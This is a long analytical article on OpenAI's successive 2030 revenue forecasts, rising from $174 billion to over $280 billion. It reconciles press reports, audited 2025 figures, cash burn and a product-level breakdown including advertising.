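# OpenAI's 2030 revenue forecast and its rise from about $200 billion to over $280 billion

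## What the two forecasts are and where the figures come from

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forecast in 2025 that its revenue would reach about $200 billion in 2030. By 20 February 2026 it was telling investors to expect more than $280 billion in 2030. The company published neither figure. Reporters got them from financial documents or from people who knew the company's plans. Both forecasts are now out of date. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported a company forecast of $350 billion for 2030, according to *Anthropic年化营收预计突破千亿美元，OpenAI预计2030年营收达3500亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A newer forecast, reported by the German investors' magazine BÖRSE ONLINE on 1 December 2026, covers only the years through 2027.

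### What OpenAI sells, and how to count it

Most of OpenAI's money comes from ChatGPT, which people can use for free or by subscription. Subscriptions cost between $20 and $200 a month in spring 2025, according to *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* from The Decoder, a site that covers AI. Companies buy subscriptions for their staff, and software developers pay by use for the API, which lets their programs call OpenAI's models. Advertising is the newest source of revenue, and OpenAI had only recently begun testing it on some users when Ghaffary (2026) reported the February forecast for Bloomberg in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. That forecast also includes sales of hardware that OpenAI had not yet shipped.

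News coverage of OpenAI mixes three measures. Revenue is the sales a company records over a period, here a calendar year. Annualized revenue, or the run rate, is one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in.

An imaginary company has sales of $0.5 billion in January, and its monthly sales grow by $0.1 billion each month, reaching $1.6 billion in December. Its revenue for the year is the sum of the twelve months, $12.6 billion. Its annualized revenue, which is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, rises from $6 billion in January to $19.2 billion in December. If all its sales arrive as cash during the year and it pays out $21 billion, it burns $8.4 billion.

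OpenAI's annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier, according to public remarks by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, that Ghaffary cites. Revenue for the whole year was $13.1 billion and cash burn was about $8 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Headlines giving $20 billion and $13 billion for 2025 could therefore both be right. The 2030 forecasts are all for full-year revenue. 金融界 warns readers about the difference because the news of OpenAI's $350 billion figure arrived together with a figure of more than $100 billion for its rival Anthropic, which was an annualized run rate.

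Professional reporters also confuse cash burn with spending. In September 2025, Wong (2025) wrote in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* that OpenAI could spend more than $8 billion that year. Reuters correctly described both amounts as cash burn in *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* (2025). Smith (2025) reported for Fortune, in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, that OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion in 2025 against $13 billion in sales. Subtracting the sales from the spending leaves about $8 or $9 billion.

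### From $174 billion to more than $280 billion

The earliest figures here come from April 2025, when The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that OpenAI expected revenue to grow from about $4 billion in 2024 to $125 billion in 2029 and $174 billion in 2030. OpenAI expected much of the growth to come from products it did not yet sell, including AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and some way of earning money from free users of ChatGPT.

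Accounts differ on where the figures came from. The Decoder writes that The Information reviewed internal documents. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, describes the sources as anonymous "potential and current investors". These accounts can both be true, since a company raising money gives its projections to prospective investors, who can pass the documents on.

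Battelle called the projection a fantasy. He also cited the technology critic Ed Zitron, who complained that The Information had accepted OpenAI's claims as reasonable. Neither disputed that the forecast came from OpenAI. For every figure that follows, good sourcing can establish what OpenAI told investors, but not whether OpenAI will reach that number.

The $200 billion figure also came from The Information, which reported on 5 September 2025 that OpenAI had raised its 2030 revenue forecast to about that level. The same report put cash burn through 2029 at $115 billion, about $80 billion more than previously expected, and headlines focused on the cash burn. This appears to be the most thinly sourced report in the sequence. Reuters noted that The Information cited no source, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Wong added that OpenAI had told investors about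 the new projection, though The Information did not say how or when.

Better evidence for the 2025 projections came in November, when The Wall Street Journal obtained financial documents that investors had received over the summer. Smith's Fortune article on the Journal's findings gives about $200 billion in annual revenue by 2030. It does not make clear whether that number comes from the Journal's documents or from The Information, whose $115 billion figure it also quotes. Fortune discloses that it used generative AI for the article's first draft and that an editor checked the facts. Documents from the summer of 2025 cannot contain a revision of a forecast reported that September, so the November coverage described roughly the same plan again. It is not evidence that OpenAI reviewed its forecast after two months and kept it.

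In the Journal's documents, projected cash burn is 57% of revenue in both 2026 and 2027. The Information's figures for cash burn in those years were $17 billion and $35 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Dividing the burn by 0.57 gives revenue of about $30 billion in 2026 and $61 billion in 2027. This inference about the early years of the September 2025 forecast holds only if both reports drew on the same projections.

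OpenAI's public statements that autumn, as quoted by Smith, did not confirm, correct or deny the $200 billion forecast. A spokesman told the Journal that demand for AI exceeded the available computing capacity. Friar said that the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much.

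### Four reports on 20 February 2026

Four news organizations reported the February 2026 forecast on the same day, starting with CNBC. Ghaffary credits CNBC in her Bloomberg report but attributes the figure of more than $280 billion to her own source, "a person familiar with the matter" who asked for anonymity because the matter was private. Reuters also cited a person familiar with the matter.

The Information's reporters Sri Muppidi and Stephanie Palazzolo worked from documents containing OpenAI's financial forecasts. In the article's opening lines, The Information reported that OpenAI expected about 27% more revenue over the next five years than it had previously. A headline on its site put the increase at $141 billion through 2030. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 alone was $284 billion. The amounts The Decoder took from the report add up to $282.5 billion, with around $150 billion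 from consumers, $70 billion from business subscriptions, $47.5 billion from the API and $15 billion from hardware and other new products. Rounding in the consumer figure would be enough to account for the $1.5 billion difference.

An article counts as separate evidence if its reporter cites a document she has seen or a person she has spoken to, even an anonymous one. It adds no evidence if it attributes its information to another news organization, however reputable the outlet that published it. Bloomberg has published both kinds. Ghaffary's February 2026 article has its own source and counts as confirmation, whereas Wong's September 2025 article repeats what The Information had reported. The Decoder's articles also repeat The Information's reporting. They are useful because they preserve details from behind its paywall, but they don't independently confirm them.

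The reports also differ in their figures, which suggests that the reporters didn't copy from one another. Ghaffary's source described a plan to spend about $600 billion by 2030, while The Information's documents showed $665 billion for running and training AI models. The February reports also compared OpenAI's 2025 revenue with different earlier projections, one of $10 billion and the other of about $13 billion. Fortune posted Ghaffary's article at 7:31 p.m. Eastern time, almost an hour and a half before The Information published its news brief on the forecast at 5:54 p.m. Pacific time. The Information's full article may have gone up before the brief, so the timing supports the case for independent reporting but doesn't prove it.

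Secondhand reports also introduce errors. Battelle gives $129 billion for 2029, while The Decoder, summarizing the same article, gives $125 billion. A December 2026 dpa-AFX news agency report in BÖRSE ONLINE, based on both The Information and Bloomberg, values OpenAI at $1.25 billion. The agency evidently meant trillion, since the same report mentions a March funding round at around $850 billion. When two versions of a figure conflict, the one closer to the source document is the safer choice.

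The February figure is well sourced by these standards. At least one set of documents and two reporters' own sources support it, which is more than the September 2025 forecast had when it first appeared. These sources are not fully independent, though. The reporters' unnamed sources may be the same person, and they were describing OpenAI's own projections at a time when, as Ghaffary reports, the company was close to finalizing the first phase of a funding round likely to bring in more than $100 billion. The four newsrooms reported OpenAI's forecast rather than making their own, so their agreement on $280 billion is no reason to be more confident that OpenAI will earn it.

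OpenAI disclosed much less publicly. The only figure in Ghaffary's report attributed to a named executive is Friar's run rate of more than $20 billion, which is for 2025 and is a different measure from the one in the forecast.

### One year's revenue, not a running total

The $280 billion is OpenAI's forecast revenue for the single year 2030. Readers often mistake it for the total OpenAI expects to earn up to 2030, because many of the related figures are totals over several years: the $600 billion and the $665 billion of planned spending, the $115 billion of cash burn through 2029, and the $141 billion by which OpenAI raised its revenue forecasts. The phrases "by 2030" and "through 2030" are also easy to confuse in a headline.

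The $280 billion figure must be revenue for 2030 alone, because The Information's figures for the increase imply a much larger total for 2026 to 2030. The increase is $141 billion, or 27% of the earlier five-year total. That puts the earlier total at about $520 billion ($141 billion divided by 0.27) and the new one at about $660 billion. A five-year total of $280 billion would be less than half of the new total, and well below even the older forecasts.

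| Revenue | Spring 2025 forecast | September 2025 forecast | February 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $29 billion | about $30 billion (implied) | $30 billion |
| 2027 | $54 billion | about $61 billion (implied) | about $62 billion |
| 2030 | $174 billion | about $200 billion | more than $280 billion |
| Total, 2026–2030 | $468 billion | about $520 billion (implied) | about $660 billion (implied) |

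The spring 2025 column uses the yearly figures in The Decoder. The February 2026 forecast's entries for 2026 and 2027 come from The Decoder's later article. The implied entries come from the divisions above.

Confusing the five-year total with the 2030 figure also distorts the size of the revision. OpenAI raised its five-year forecast by 27%, but its forecast for 2030 alone rose by at least 40%, from about $200 billion to more than $280 billion. The percentages differ because the increase is not spread evenly across the years. If the implied figures are right, the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 hardly changed between September 2025 and February 2026. The year 2030 accounts for more than half of the additional $141 billion, and nearly all the rest falls in 2028 and 2029. Meeting the February forecast in 2026 and 2027 would therefore show only that OpenAI was on track with its 2025 forecast.

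## Checking 2025 revenue against the projection it beat

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, about three and a half times the $3.7 billion of 2024. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published the main figures in June 2026 from a leaked copy of the company's audited accounts. The result bears on the 2030 forecast because CNBC and Reuters reported in February that revenue of $13 billion had far exceeded a $10 billion projection. However, OpenAI's own forecasts from 2025 had already put the year's revenue at about $13 billion.

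The revenue figure is well supported. People familiar with the matter confirmed the accounts to the Financial Times (*OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*). The amount also matches the $13.1 billion that The Information had found in company documents four months earlier. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, repeated the numbers but reserved judgment on documents she had not seen.

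Zitron had no motive to flatter OpenAI, since he had long argued that its sales were much lower than reported. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog post criticizing him, quotes his claim that OpenAI took in "a mere $2.27 billion" in the first half of 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI had told shareholders $4.3 billion, and the accounts Zitron later published fit that figure far better. To match those accounts after a first half of only $2.27 billion, OpenAI would have needed $10.8 billion in the second half, an average of $1.8 billion a month. Its sales reached that level only near the end of the year.

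### $13 billion for the year, $20 billion at the end of it

OpenAI's revenue was $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves about $8.8 billion for the second half. The Saudi newspaper Okaz, summarizing The Information, reported monthly revenue of about $1 billion in July. The Financial Times reported $2 billion a month by the end of the year. Muppidi's *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap* gives annualized revenue at the end of the year as $21.4 billion.

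Twelve months at $2 billion would total $24 billion, though, not $21.4 billion. Most of the difference comes from OpenAI's method. The company multiplies its last four weeks of revenue by 12, as Muppidi explains, but twelve four-week periods cover only 336 days. An annualized figure of $21.4 billion means $1.78 billion in four weeks, or about $1.94 billion in an average calendar month, so OpenAI's annualized figures understate its pace by about 8%. As of June 2025, they also excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals.

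The same distinction explains a remark by Sam Altman that seemed to contradict the accounts. On a podcast released on 31 October 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked him how a company with $13 billion in revenue could make $1.4 trillion in commitments. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied, as Ma (2025) recounts in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*. This was wrong for calendar 2025 but right for OpenAI's annualized revenue that week. A steady climb from $12 billion in July to $21.4 billion in December would put the annualized figure at $17 billion or $18 billion in late October.

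Some outlets misread the remark. The Daily Upside's *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI* reported that OpenAI was on track for "well more" than $13 billion in revenue that year. When Altman said in November that annualized revenue would pass $20 billion, the website Parameter called this a sharp rise from Friar's September estimate of $13 billion. Friar's estimate was for the whole year, and it was almost exactly right.

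### What the accounts count as revenue

Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. A company can count such sales gross, recording the full price customers pay its partner, or net, recording only the part the partner passes on. If a customer pays Microsoft $100 to use OpenAI's models and Microsoft passes on $20, OpenAI's revenue from the sale is $100 gross or $20 net.

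OpenAI in turn gives Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $10 Billion in annual revenue*. When a customer pays OpenAI $100 directly, OpenAI would normally record the whole $100 as revenue and the $20 it owes Microsoft as a cost. A 20% share of 2025 revenue is about $2.6 billion. Zitron's list has no separate line for it, but it is presumably part of the $17.2 billion he found Microsoft charged OpenAI that year. The two companies have since capped the revenue share at $38 billion, according to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), which changes how much OpenAI keeps but not its revenue.

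Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in 2025. That small amount is consistent with net counting, in which OpenAI records only its share of Microsoft's sales, although Zitron does not say what the payment was for. If all of it was a 20% share of Azure sales, customers paid Microsoft about $1.5 billion for OpenAI's models. Gross counting, which includes the full amount customers paid, would then have raised OpenAI's 2025 revenue to about $14.3 billion. The choice between net and gross matters more in comparisons with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners differently, according to the research firm Sacra. It also caused conflicting reports in 2026 that put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion and $70 billion.

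Zitron also based his low estimate on the revenue share. He used leaked records of what OpenAI owed Microsoft under the deal. At a 20% share, about $454 million owed corresponds to $2.27 billion of revenue. *Unpicking OpenAI's real revenues* (2025) suggested that the payments trail sales by one or two quarters, which would make a fast-growing company's revenue look too small. Zitron disputes this in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, saying that the amounts belong to the quarters he lists them under. If he is right, nobody has yet explained why those records disagree with the audited accounts.

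The accounts also show that two of OpenAI's investors paid it for services in 2025. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, paid $867 million, and Microsoft paid $303 million. Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *OpenAI, adding it up* that these payments made up about 9% of revenue. Everyone else paid OpenAI about $11.9 billion. The investors' payments are real revenue but weaker evidence of demand, because a shareholder has reasons to buy that other customers lack.

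### OpenAI burned $8 billion but its costs were $34 billion

According to Reuters' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (2026), OpenAI "spent $8 billion" in 2025, against a target of $9 billion. "Spent" here means cash burn, as it did in some reports the year before. The company's total costs were more than four times that amount.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
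| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue (mainly delivering the service) | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Total costs | $12.48 billion | $34 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

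All the figures in the table come from Zitron, and they can be reconciled with the $8 billion cash burn. Since OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and burned $8 billion, it spent roughly $21 billion in cash during the year. It did not pay the remaining costs, about $13 billion, in cash in 2025. The Financial Times mentions two such costs, stock given to employees and computing credits from Microsoft. Unpaid bills may explain some of the rest, since OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year.

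The net loss was larger still, at $38.5 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge. Until OpenAI restructured in late 2025, its investors held rights they could convert into a stake in the company. US accounting rules treat such rights as a debt that grows as the company's value rises. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the charge was about $30 billion, and that OpenAI lost $8 billion excluding this and other non-cash expenses.

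RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* left out the other non-cash expenses and wrongly gave $8 billion as the loss without the one-time charge. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $20.92 billion. Subtracting the $30 billion charge from $38.5 billion gives $8.5 billion, close to the article's figure, but the $38.5 billion is only the part of the net loss that the accounts assign to OpenAI itself. They assign almost $22 billion more to other holders of stakes in the business.

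### Every projection for 2025

In autumn 2024 OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025. The New York Times reported the figure that September, and The Information saw it in an investor presentation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets ambitious revenue target of $25 billion in two years*. By March 2025 the projection had risen to $12.7 billion, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Expects Revenue Will Triple to $12.7 Billion This Year* (Lipschultz and Ghaffary, 2025).

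A month later The Information reported a figure of about $13 billion, which GuruFocus' *OpenAI Charts Bold Path to $125B Revenue by 2029* (2025) repeated. This was probably the same $12.7 billion, rounded up. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks*, OpenAI's September 2025 forecast was $13 billion for the year, about $300 million more than it had previously expected. At the end of that month, Reuters' *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (2025) also gave $13 billion as the full-year target.

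| Reported in | Projection for 2025 | Reported by | Actual revenue compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | $11.6 billion | The New York Times, The Information | 13% higher |
| March 2025 | $12.7 billion | Lipschultz and Ghaffary | 3% higher |
| April 2025 | about $13 billion | The Information | about equal |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | The Information | 0.5% higher |
| February 2026 | $10 billion, date of projection unknown | CNBC, Reuters | 31% higher |

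OpenAI beat its projections, but by smaller margins when the projections were made later. The Decoder reports that The Information's documents show a margin of $100 million, the difference between $13.1 billion in revenue and the $13 billion forecast in September 2025. Using the audited figure, the margin is $70 million. By September, OpenAI already had eight months of sales to work from. Coming within 1% of a full-year forecast with four months left is good budgeting, but it is much easier than forecasting five years ahead.

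Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the same podcast as Altman that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen. His remark is consistent with all the dated projections in the table, but he gave no amounts, so it doesn't show whether any plan he saw projected $10 billion in revenue for 2025.

The cash burn target gives another reason to doubt the $10 billion revenue target. Reuters' source paired the revenue figure with a $9 billion cash burn target. The Information's table of forecasts, which The Decoder reproduces, shows 2025 cash burn of about $7 billion in the forecast from early that year and $9 billion in the one from the third quarter. The $9 billion therefore appears to come from the September 2025 forecast, which projected $13 billion in revenue for the year. Either the source combined targets from two plans, or OpenAI had another plan that no reporter has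 described.

### Where the $10 billion could have come from

The origin of the $10 billion target is unknown. Reuters does not say when OpenAI set it. Neither does Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, who repeated it in June as the company's "own internal target". The Financial Times article that Stan was summarizing does not mention one. Several explanations would produce the right number, though none has direct evidence behind it:

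- **The spring forecast without agents.** The $13 billion that OpenAI projected in April 2025 included $3 billion from AI agents, according to The Decoder. Without them, $10 billion remains, of which ChatGPT was to supply $8 billion. A cautious budget might have left out a product that OpenAI had barely begun to sell.
- **Revenue after Microsoft's share.** Taking 20% off $12.7 billion leaves $10.2 billion. In that case the February comparison set a target that excluded Microsoft's share against a result that included it.
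- **A confusion with annualized revenue.** OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its annualized revenue had reached $10 billion, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* reported. Somebody may later have mistaken that milestone for the year's target.
- **A lower target for internal use.** Companies often keep several sets of goals. But when Friar discussed OpenAI's in April 2026, she said that internal "stretch goals" may be more ambitious than the public ones, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Hits Core Targets Despite Stretch Goals*. This explanation needs an internal goal well below what investors had heard.

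The forecast without agents is the closest match because it gives exactly $10 billion. But it gives that result only with rounded figures, which can easily match by chance.

### How much of the new forecast the 2025 result explains

In September 2025, OpenAI forecast that its revenue would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to about $200 billion in 2030. Actual 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, 0.8% higher than forecast. If OpenAI had kept the same yearly growth rates and changed only the starting point, its 2030 forecast would also have risen by 0.8%, to about $201.5 billion. The February 2026 forecast for 2030 was at least $80 billion higher than the old one, so the better 2025 result would account for less than 2% of the increase.

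The $200 billion forecast did not start from $10 billion of revenue in 2025. Even if OpenAI once had a target that low, it had dropped it by the time it forecast $200 billion. Had the forecast started from $10 billion, the same calculation would give about $262 billion for 2030, most of the way to $280 billion. A reader who accepts the February comparison could therefore easily conclude that OpenAI had simply projected a very strong 2025 forward.

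OpenAI's best reply is that a strong year can justify raising forecasts for later years by more than the extra revenue it brought in. In November, people who spoke to Reuters expected annualized revenue of about $20 billion at the end of December (*OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports*, 2025). It reached $21.4 billion, 7% more. Ghaffary links the new forecast to strong momentum in subscription sales. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, believes sales would have grown faster if OpenAI had had more compute, the chips and data centers that run the models. Compute and annualized revenue both grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025. If she is right, the 2025 result understates demand, and OpenAI could reasonably expect to sell more if it expects to have more compute.

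This reply has some merit, but it does not fit the revision very well. Stronger demand at the end of 2025 should have raised the 2026 forecast first, and OpenAI left that forecast at about $30 billion. Friar's comparison covers only three years, and higher sales could also be causing the growth in compute, since a company with more sales can afford more of it. Raising the whole September forecast by 7% would be a generous allowance for momentum, and it would bring 2030 revenue to only $214 billion. Most of the increase, at least $66 billion, would still depend on what OpenAI expects to sell later in the decade.

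## Splitting the increase by product

Advertising seems to account for most of the roughly $80 billion that OpenAI added to its 2030 forecast between September 2025 and February 2026. The evidence is indirect because the two forecasts use different revenue categories. When the categories are matched as closely as possible, the increase is about $57 billion for advertising and new products, $22.5 billion for the API and only $3 billion for subscriptions. OpenAI has not published this breakdown, which is reconstructed from press reports. The estimate depends on the assumptions that an advertising forecast that came out in April 2026 belongs to the February forecast and that OpenAI now counts agents with its subscriptions.

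### Two forecasts with different categories

The September 2025 forecast had four product lines, which The Decoder lists year by year from The Information's report.

| Year | ChatGPT | API | Agents | New products and free users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | none | $13 billion |
| 2026 | $20 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | $30 billion |
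| 2027 | $35 billion | $8 billion | $7 billion | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| 2028 | $50 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| 2029 | $70 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | $35 billion | $145 billion |
| 2030 | $90 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion | $60 billion | $200 billion |

All amounts are approximate. The totals for 2026 and 2027 nearly match those implied by The Wall Street Journal's cash burn percentages, which makes it more likely that the Journal's documents and The Information's report described the same plan.

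The ChatGPT line is mainly subscriptions. Agents had a separate line, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI planned in spring 2025 to charge between $2,000 and $20,000 a month per agent. The line for new products and free users totals $127 billion from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI expected about $110 billion of that to come from free ChatGPT users, through shopping commissions or possibly advertising.

The February 2026 forecast also had four lines, but not the same four. The Decoder and Salis, who writes for the website Aigazine, both summarized The Information's figures for 2030 but disagree about three of them.

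| 2030 revenue, February 2026 forecast | The Decoder | Salis |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Business subscriptions | $70 billion | $78 billion |
| API | $47.5 billion | $40 billion |
| Hardware and other new products | $15 billion | $16 billion |
| Total | $282.5 billion | $284 billion |

Only Salis's amounts add up to exactly the $284 billion that The Information gives. But Salis also puts OpenAI's 2023 revenue at around $18 billion, when it was about $1 billion, so the matching total is not enough reason to prefer Salis's figures.

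The two accounts give nearly the same total for business subscriptions and the API combined, $117.5 billion in one and $118 billion in the other. They differ mainly over which of the two categories about $8 billion of sales to companies belongs in. Salis gives the lower API figure even though it includes sales through Microsoft's Azure, which should raise it, so Azure doesn't explain the difference. The calculations below use The Decoder's amounts and then test Salis's.

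Subtracting one forecast from the other line by line would be misleading because the lines cover different products. The September forecast put ChatGPT at $90 billion. That figure presumably included business subscriptions, which had no separate line, and it excluded revenue from free users. The February forecast put consumer revenue at $150 billion, which excludes business subscriptions and includes advertising, so the $60 billion difference doesn't measure growth in the same business. Agents, forecast at $25 billion in September, have no line in February.

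### How much of the consumer revenue is advertising

In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) gave OpenAI's advertising forecast for each year, citing a source familiar with its recent presentations to investors. OpenAI expected $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. The Information's figures were slightly different for 2026 ($2.4 billion) and 2030 ($102 billion). *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (Drecksler, 2026) puts the $102 billion at 36% of OpenAI's projected revenue that year.

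These figures probably belong to the February forecast. Dividing $102 billion by $284 billion gives 36%, so the percentage is based on the February total. The Information also gave both amounts in the same article. Axios reports that the advertising forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, the same target The Decoder found in the February forecast.

OpenAI could still have moved forecast revenue from subscriptions to advertising between February and April while leaving the total at $284 billion. Nobody outside the company would have seen the change.

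The $102 billion in advertising revenue must be mostly in the consumer line, because no other line is large enough to include it. Salis's description of the consumer line also mentions advertising. Advertising would therefore make up most of the $150 billion in consumer revenue in 2030, leaving $48 billion for everything else OpenAI expected to sell to consumers, mainly subscriptions.

The yearly advertising figures also fit the timing of the increase in OpenAI's total forecast, which falls mostly in the later years. In September 2025, OpenAI expected $2 billion from new products and free users in 2026 and $10 billion in 2027. Forecast revenue from advertising alone exceeds the September forecast by only $0.5 billion in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027, but by $5 billion in 2028, $18 billion in 2029 and at least $40 billion in 2030.

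### Regrouping the lines

Three groups are broad enough to compare across both forecasts: subscriptions and agents, the API, and advertising and new products.

| 2030 revenue | September 2025 forecast | February 2026 forecast | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions and agents | $115 billion | $118 billion | $3 billion | 4% |
| API | $25 billion | $47.5 billion | $22.5 billion | 27% |
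| Advertising and new products | $60 billion | $117 billion | $57 billion | 69% |
| Total | $200 billion | $282.5 billion | $82.5 billion | 100% |

The September figure for subscriptions and agents combines $90 billion from ChatGPT and $25 billion from agents. The February figure combines $48 billion of non-advertising consumer revenue and $70 billion from business subscriptions. For advertising and new products, the September forecast lists a single figure of $60 billion. The February figure combines $102 billion from advertising and $15 billion from hardware and other new products.

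The $3 billion increase for subscriptions and agents is too small to mean much. The Decoder reports "nearly" $90 billion and "around" $150 billion, so rounding could double the increase or turn it into a decrease. The $48 billion may also include shopping commissions, which were grouped with free users in September. If it does, and OpenAI still expected more than $3 billion a year from them, its forecast for subscriptions and agents fell.

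Hardware adds little to the increase. According to The Decoder, OpenAI expected hardware and other new products to bring in $100 million in 2026, $1.5 billion in 2027 and $15 billion in 2030. OpenAI's first device could ship in spring 2027.

Five-year totals give a similar result. The advertising forecast adds up to about $193 billion from 2026 to 2030, compared with the $110 billion that OpenAI had expected from free users over the same years. The difference of $83 billion is 59% of the $141 billion that OpenAI added to its forecasts through 2030. This calculation does not depend on how agents are classified, but it still assumes that the advertising figures are part of the February forecast.

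### What happens if the assumptions are wrong

The next table repeats the calculation with different assumptions. Each row gives the change in 2030 revenue from the September forecast to the February one.

| Assumption | Subscriptions | API | Advertising and new products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents count as subscriptions, advertising is $102 billion | +$3 billion | +$22.5 billion | +$57 billion |
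| Advertising is $100 billion, as in Axios | +$5 billion | +$22.5 billion | +$55 billion |
| Salis's amounts replace The Decoder's | +$11 billion | +$15 billion | +$58 billion |
| Agents count as API revenue | +$28 billion | −$2.5 billion | +$57 billion |
| Agents count as new products | +$28 billion | +$22.5 billion | +$32 billion |
| Advertising was only 20% of revenue in February | +$48.5 billion | +$22.5 billion | +$11.5 billion |

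How to classify agents is the smaller problem. eMarketer, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that OpenAI was considering building agents into ChatGPT instead of selling them separately, so it is reasonable to count them with subscriptions. Companies can also build their own agents through the API, so some of the revenue may have gone there. Advertising and new products have the largest increase wherever the $25 billion from agents is counted, but the API's result ranges from a gain of $22.5 billion to a small loss.

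The date of the advertising forecast matters much more. The 20% in the last row comes from November 2025, when The Information reported that OpenAI expected new products related to shopping and advertising to bring in about that share of its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects to Have 220 Million Paid Subscribers by 2030*. If OpenAI had kept the same share in February, advertising and shopping would bring in $56.5 billion in 2030, and subscriptions would account for well over half of the increase.

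The consumer total stays at $150 billion, so each $10 billion less from advertising in the February forecast means $10 billion more from subscriptions. The two increases are equal if advertising in that forecast is $75 billion. Subscriptions would have had the larger increase only if OpenAI added more than $25 billion to its 2030 advertising forecast between February and April without changing its total. That is possible, but no report mentions such a change.

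### Whether subscriptions drove the revision

Ghaffary, by contrast, linked the February forecast to subscription sales and described advertising as a potential new source of revenue. The Decoder took a similar view that month, under the heading "Consumer Subscriptions Fuel Revenue While Hardware Takes a Back Seat." Both articles came out about seven weeks before the advertising forecast. Without that forecast, the $150 billion of consumer revenue seems to come from subscriptions.

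Ghaffary is right about how OpenAI gets from its present revenue to $280 billion. The September 2025 forecast put revenue from ChatGPT and agents at about $11 billion for 2025. To reach $118 billion in 2030, that annual revenue would have to grow by $107 billion, about 40% of all the growth OpenAI needs. Business subscriptions would have to grow the most, from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2030. If subscriptions stopped growing, OpenAI would fall far short of the forecast however well its advertising sold.

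Most of the growth in subscriptions was already in the $200 billion forecast, so subscriptions explain very little of the $80 billion increase, even if they are essential to reaching $280 billion. Advertising best explains why OpenAI became more optimistic between September and February, followed by the API.

Momentum may also have changed the mix of subscriptions without changing the total much. Nobody has reported how OpenAI split the $90 billion for ChatGPT between consumers and businesses in September, so a large increase for businesses could have offset a cut for consumers. This is plausible because OpenAI's business customers were bringing in more revenue than its consumers by August 2026, months earlier than the company had planned, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

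Ghaffary's explanation fits the previous revision better. Between spring and September 2025, OpenAI raised its 2030 forecast by $26 billion, from $174 billion to $200 billion. It raised the ChatGPT part of that forecast by 40% to nearly $90 billion, also an increase of about $26 billion, so strong subscription sales account for an amount equal to the whole revision. The Information reported at the time that ChatGPT's revenue growth was accelerating faster than OpenAI had projected half a year earlier.

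### Product forecasts that moved in opposite directions

When OpenAI raised its overall revenue forecast in September 2025, it cut its API forecast by $5 billion over the next five years and its forecast for agents by $26 billion, according to eMarketer. The Decoder's tables of the old and new forecasts instead show cuts of $16 billion for the API and $14 billion for agents between 2025 and 2029. The combined cut is almost the same, at $30 billion in the tables and $31 billion in eMarketer's article.

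| 2029 revenue | Spring 2025 forecast | September 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| API | $22 billion | $15 billion |
| Agents | $28 billion | $25 billion |
| New products and free users | $25 billion | $35 billion |
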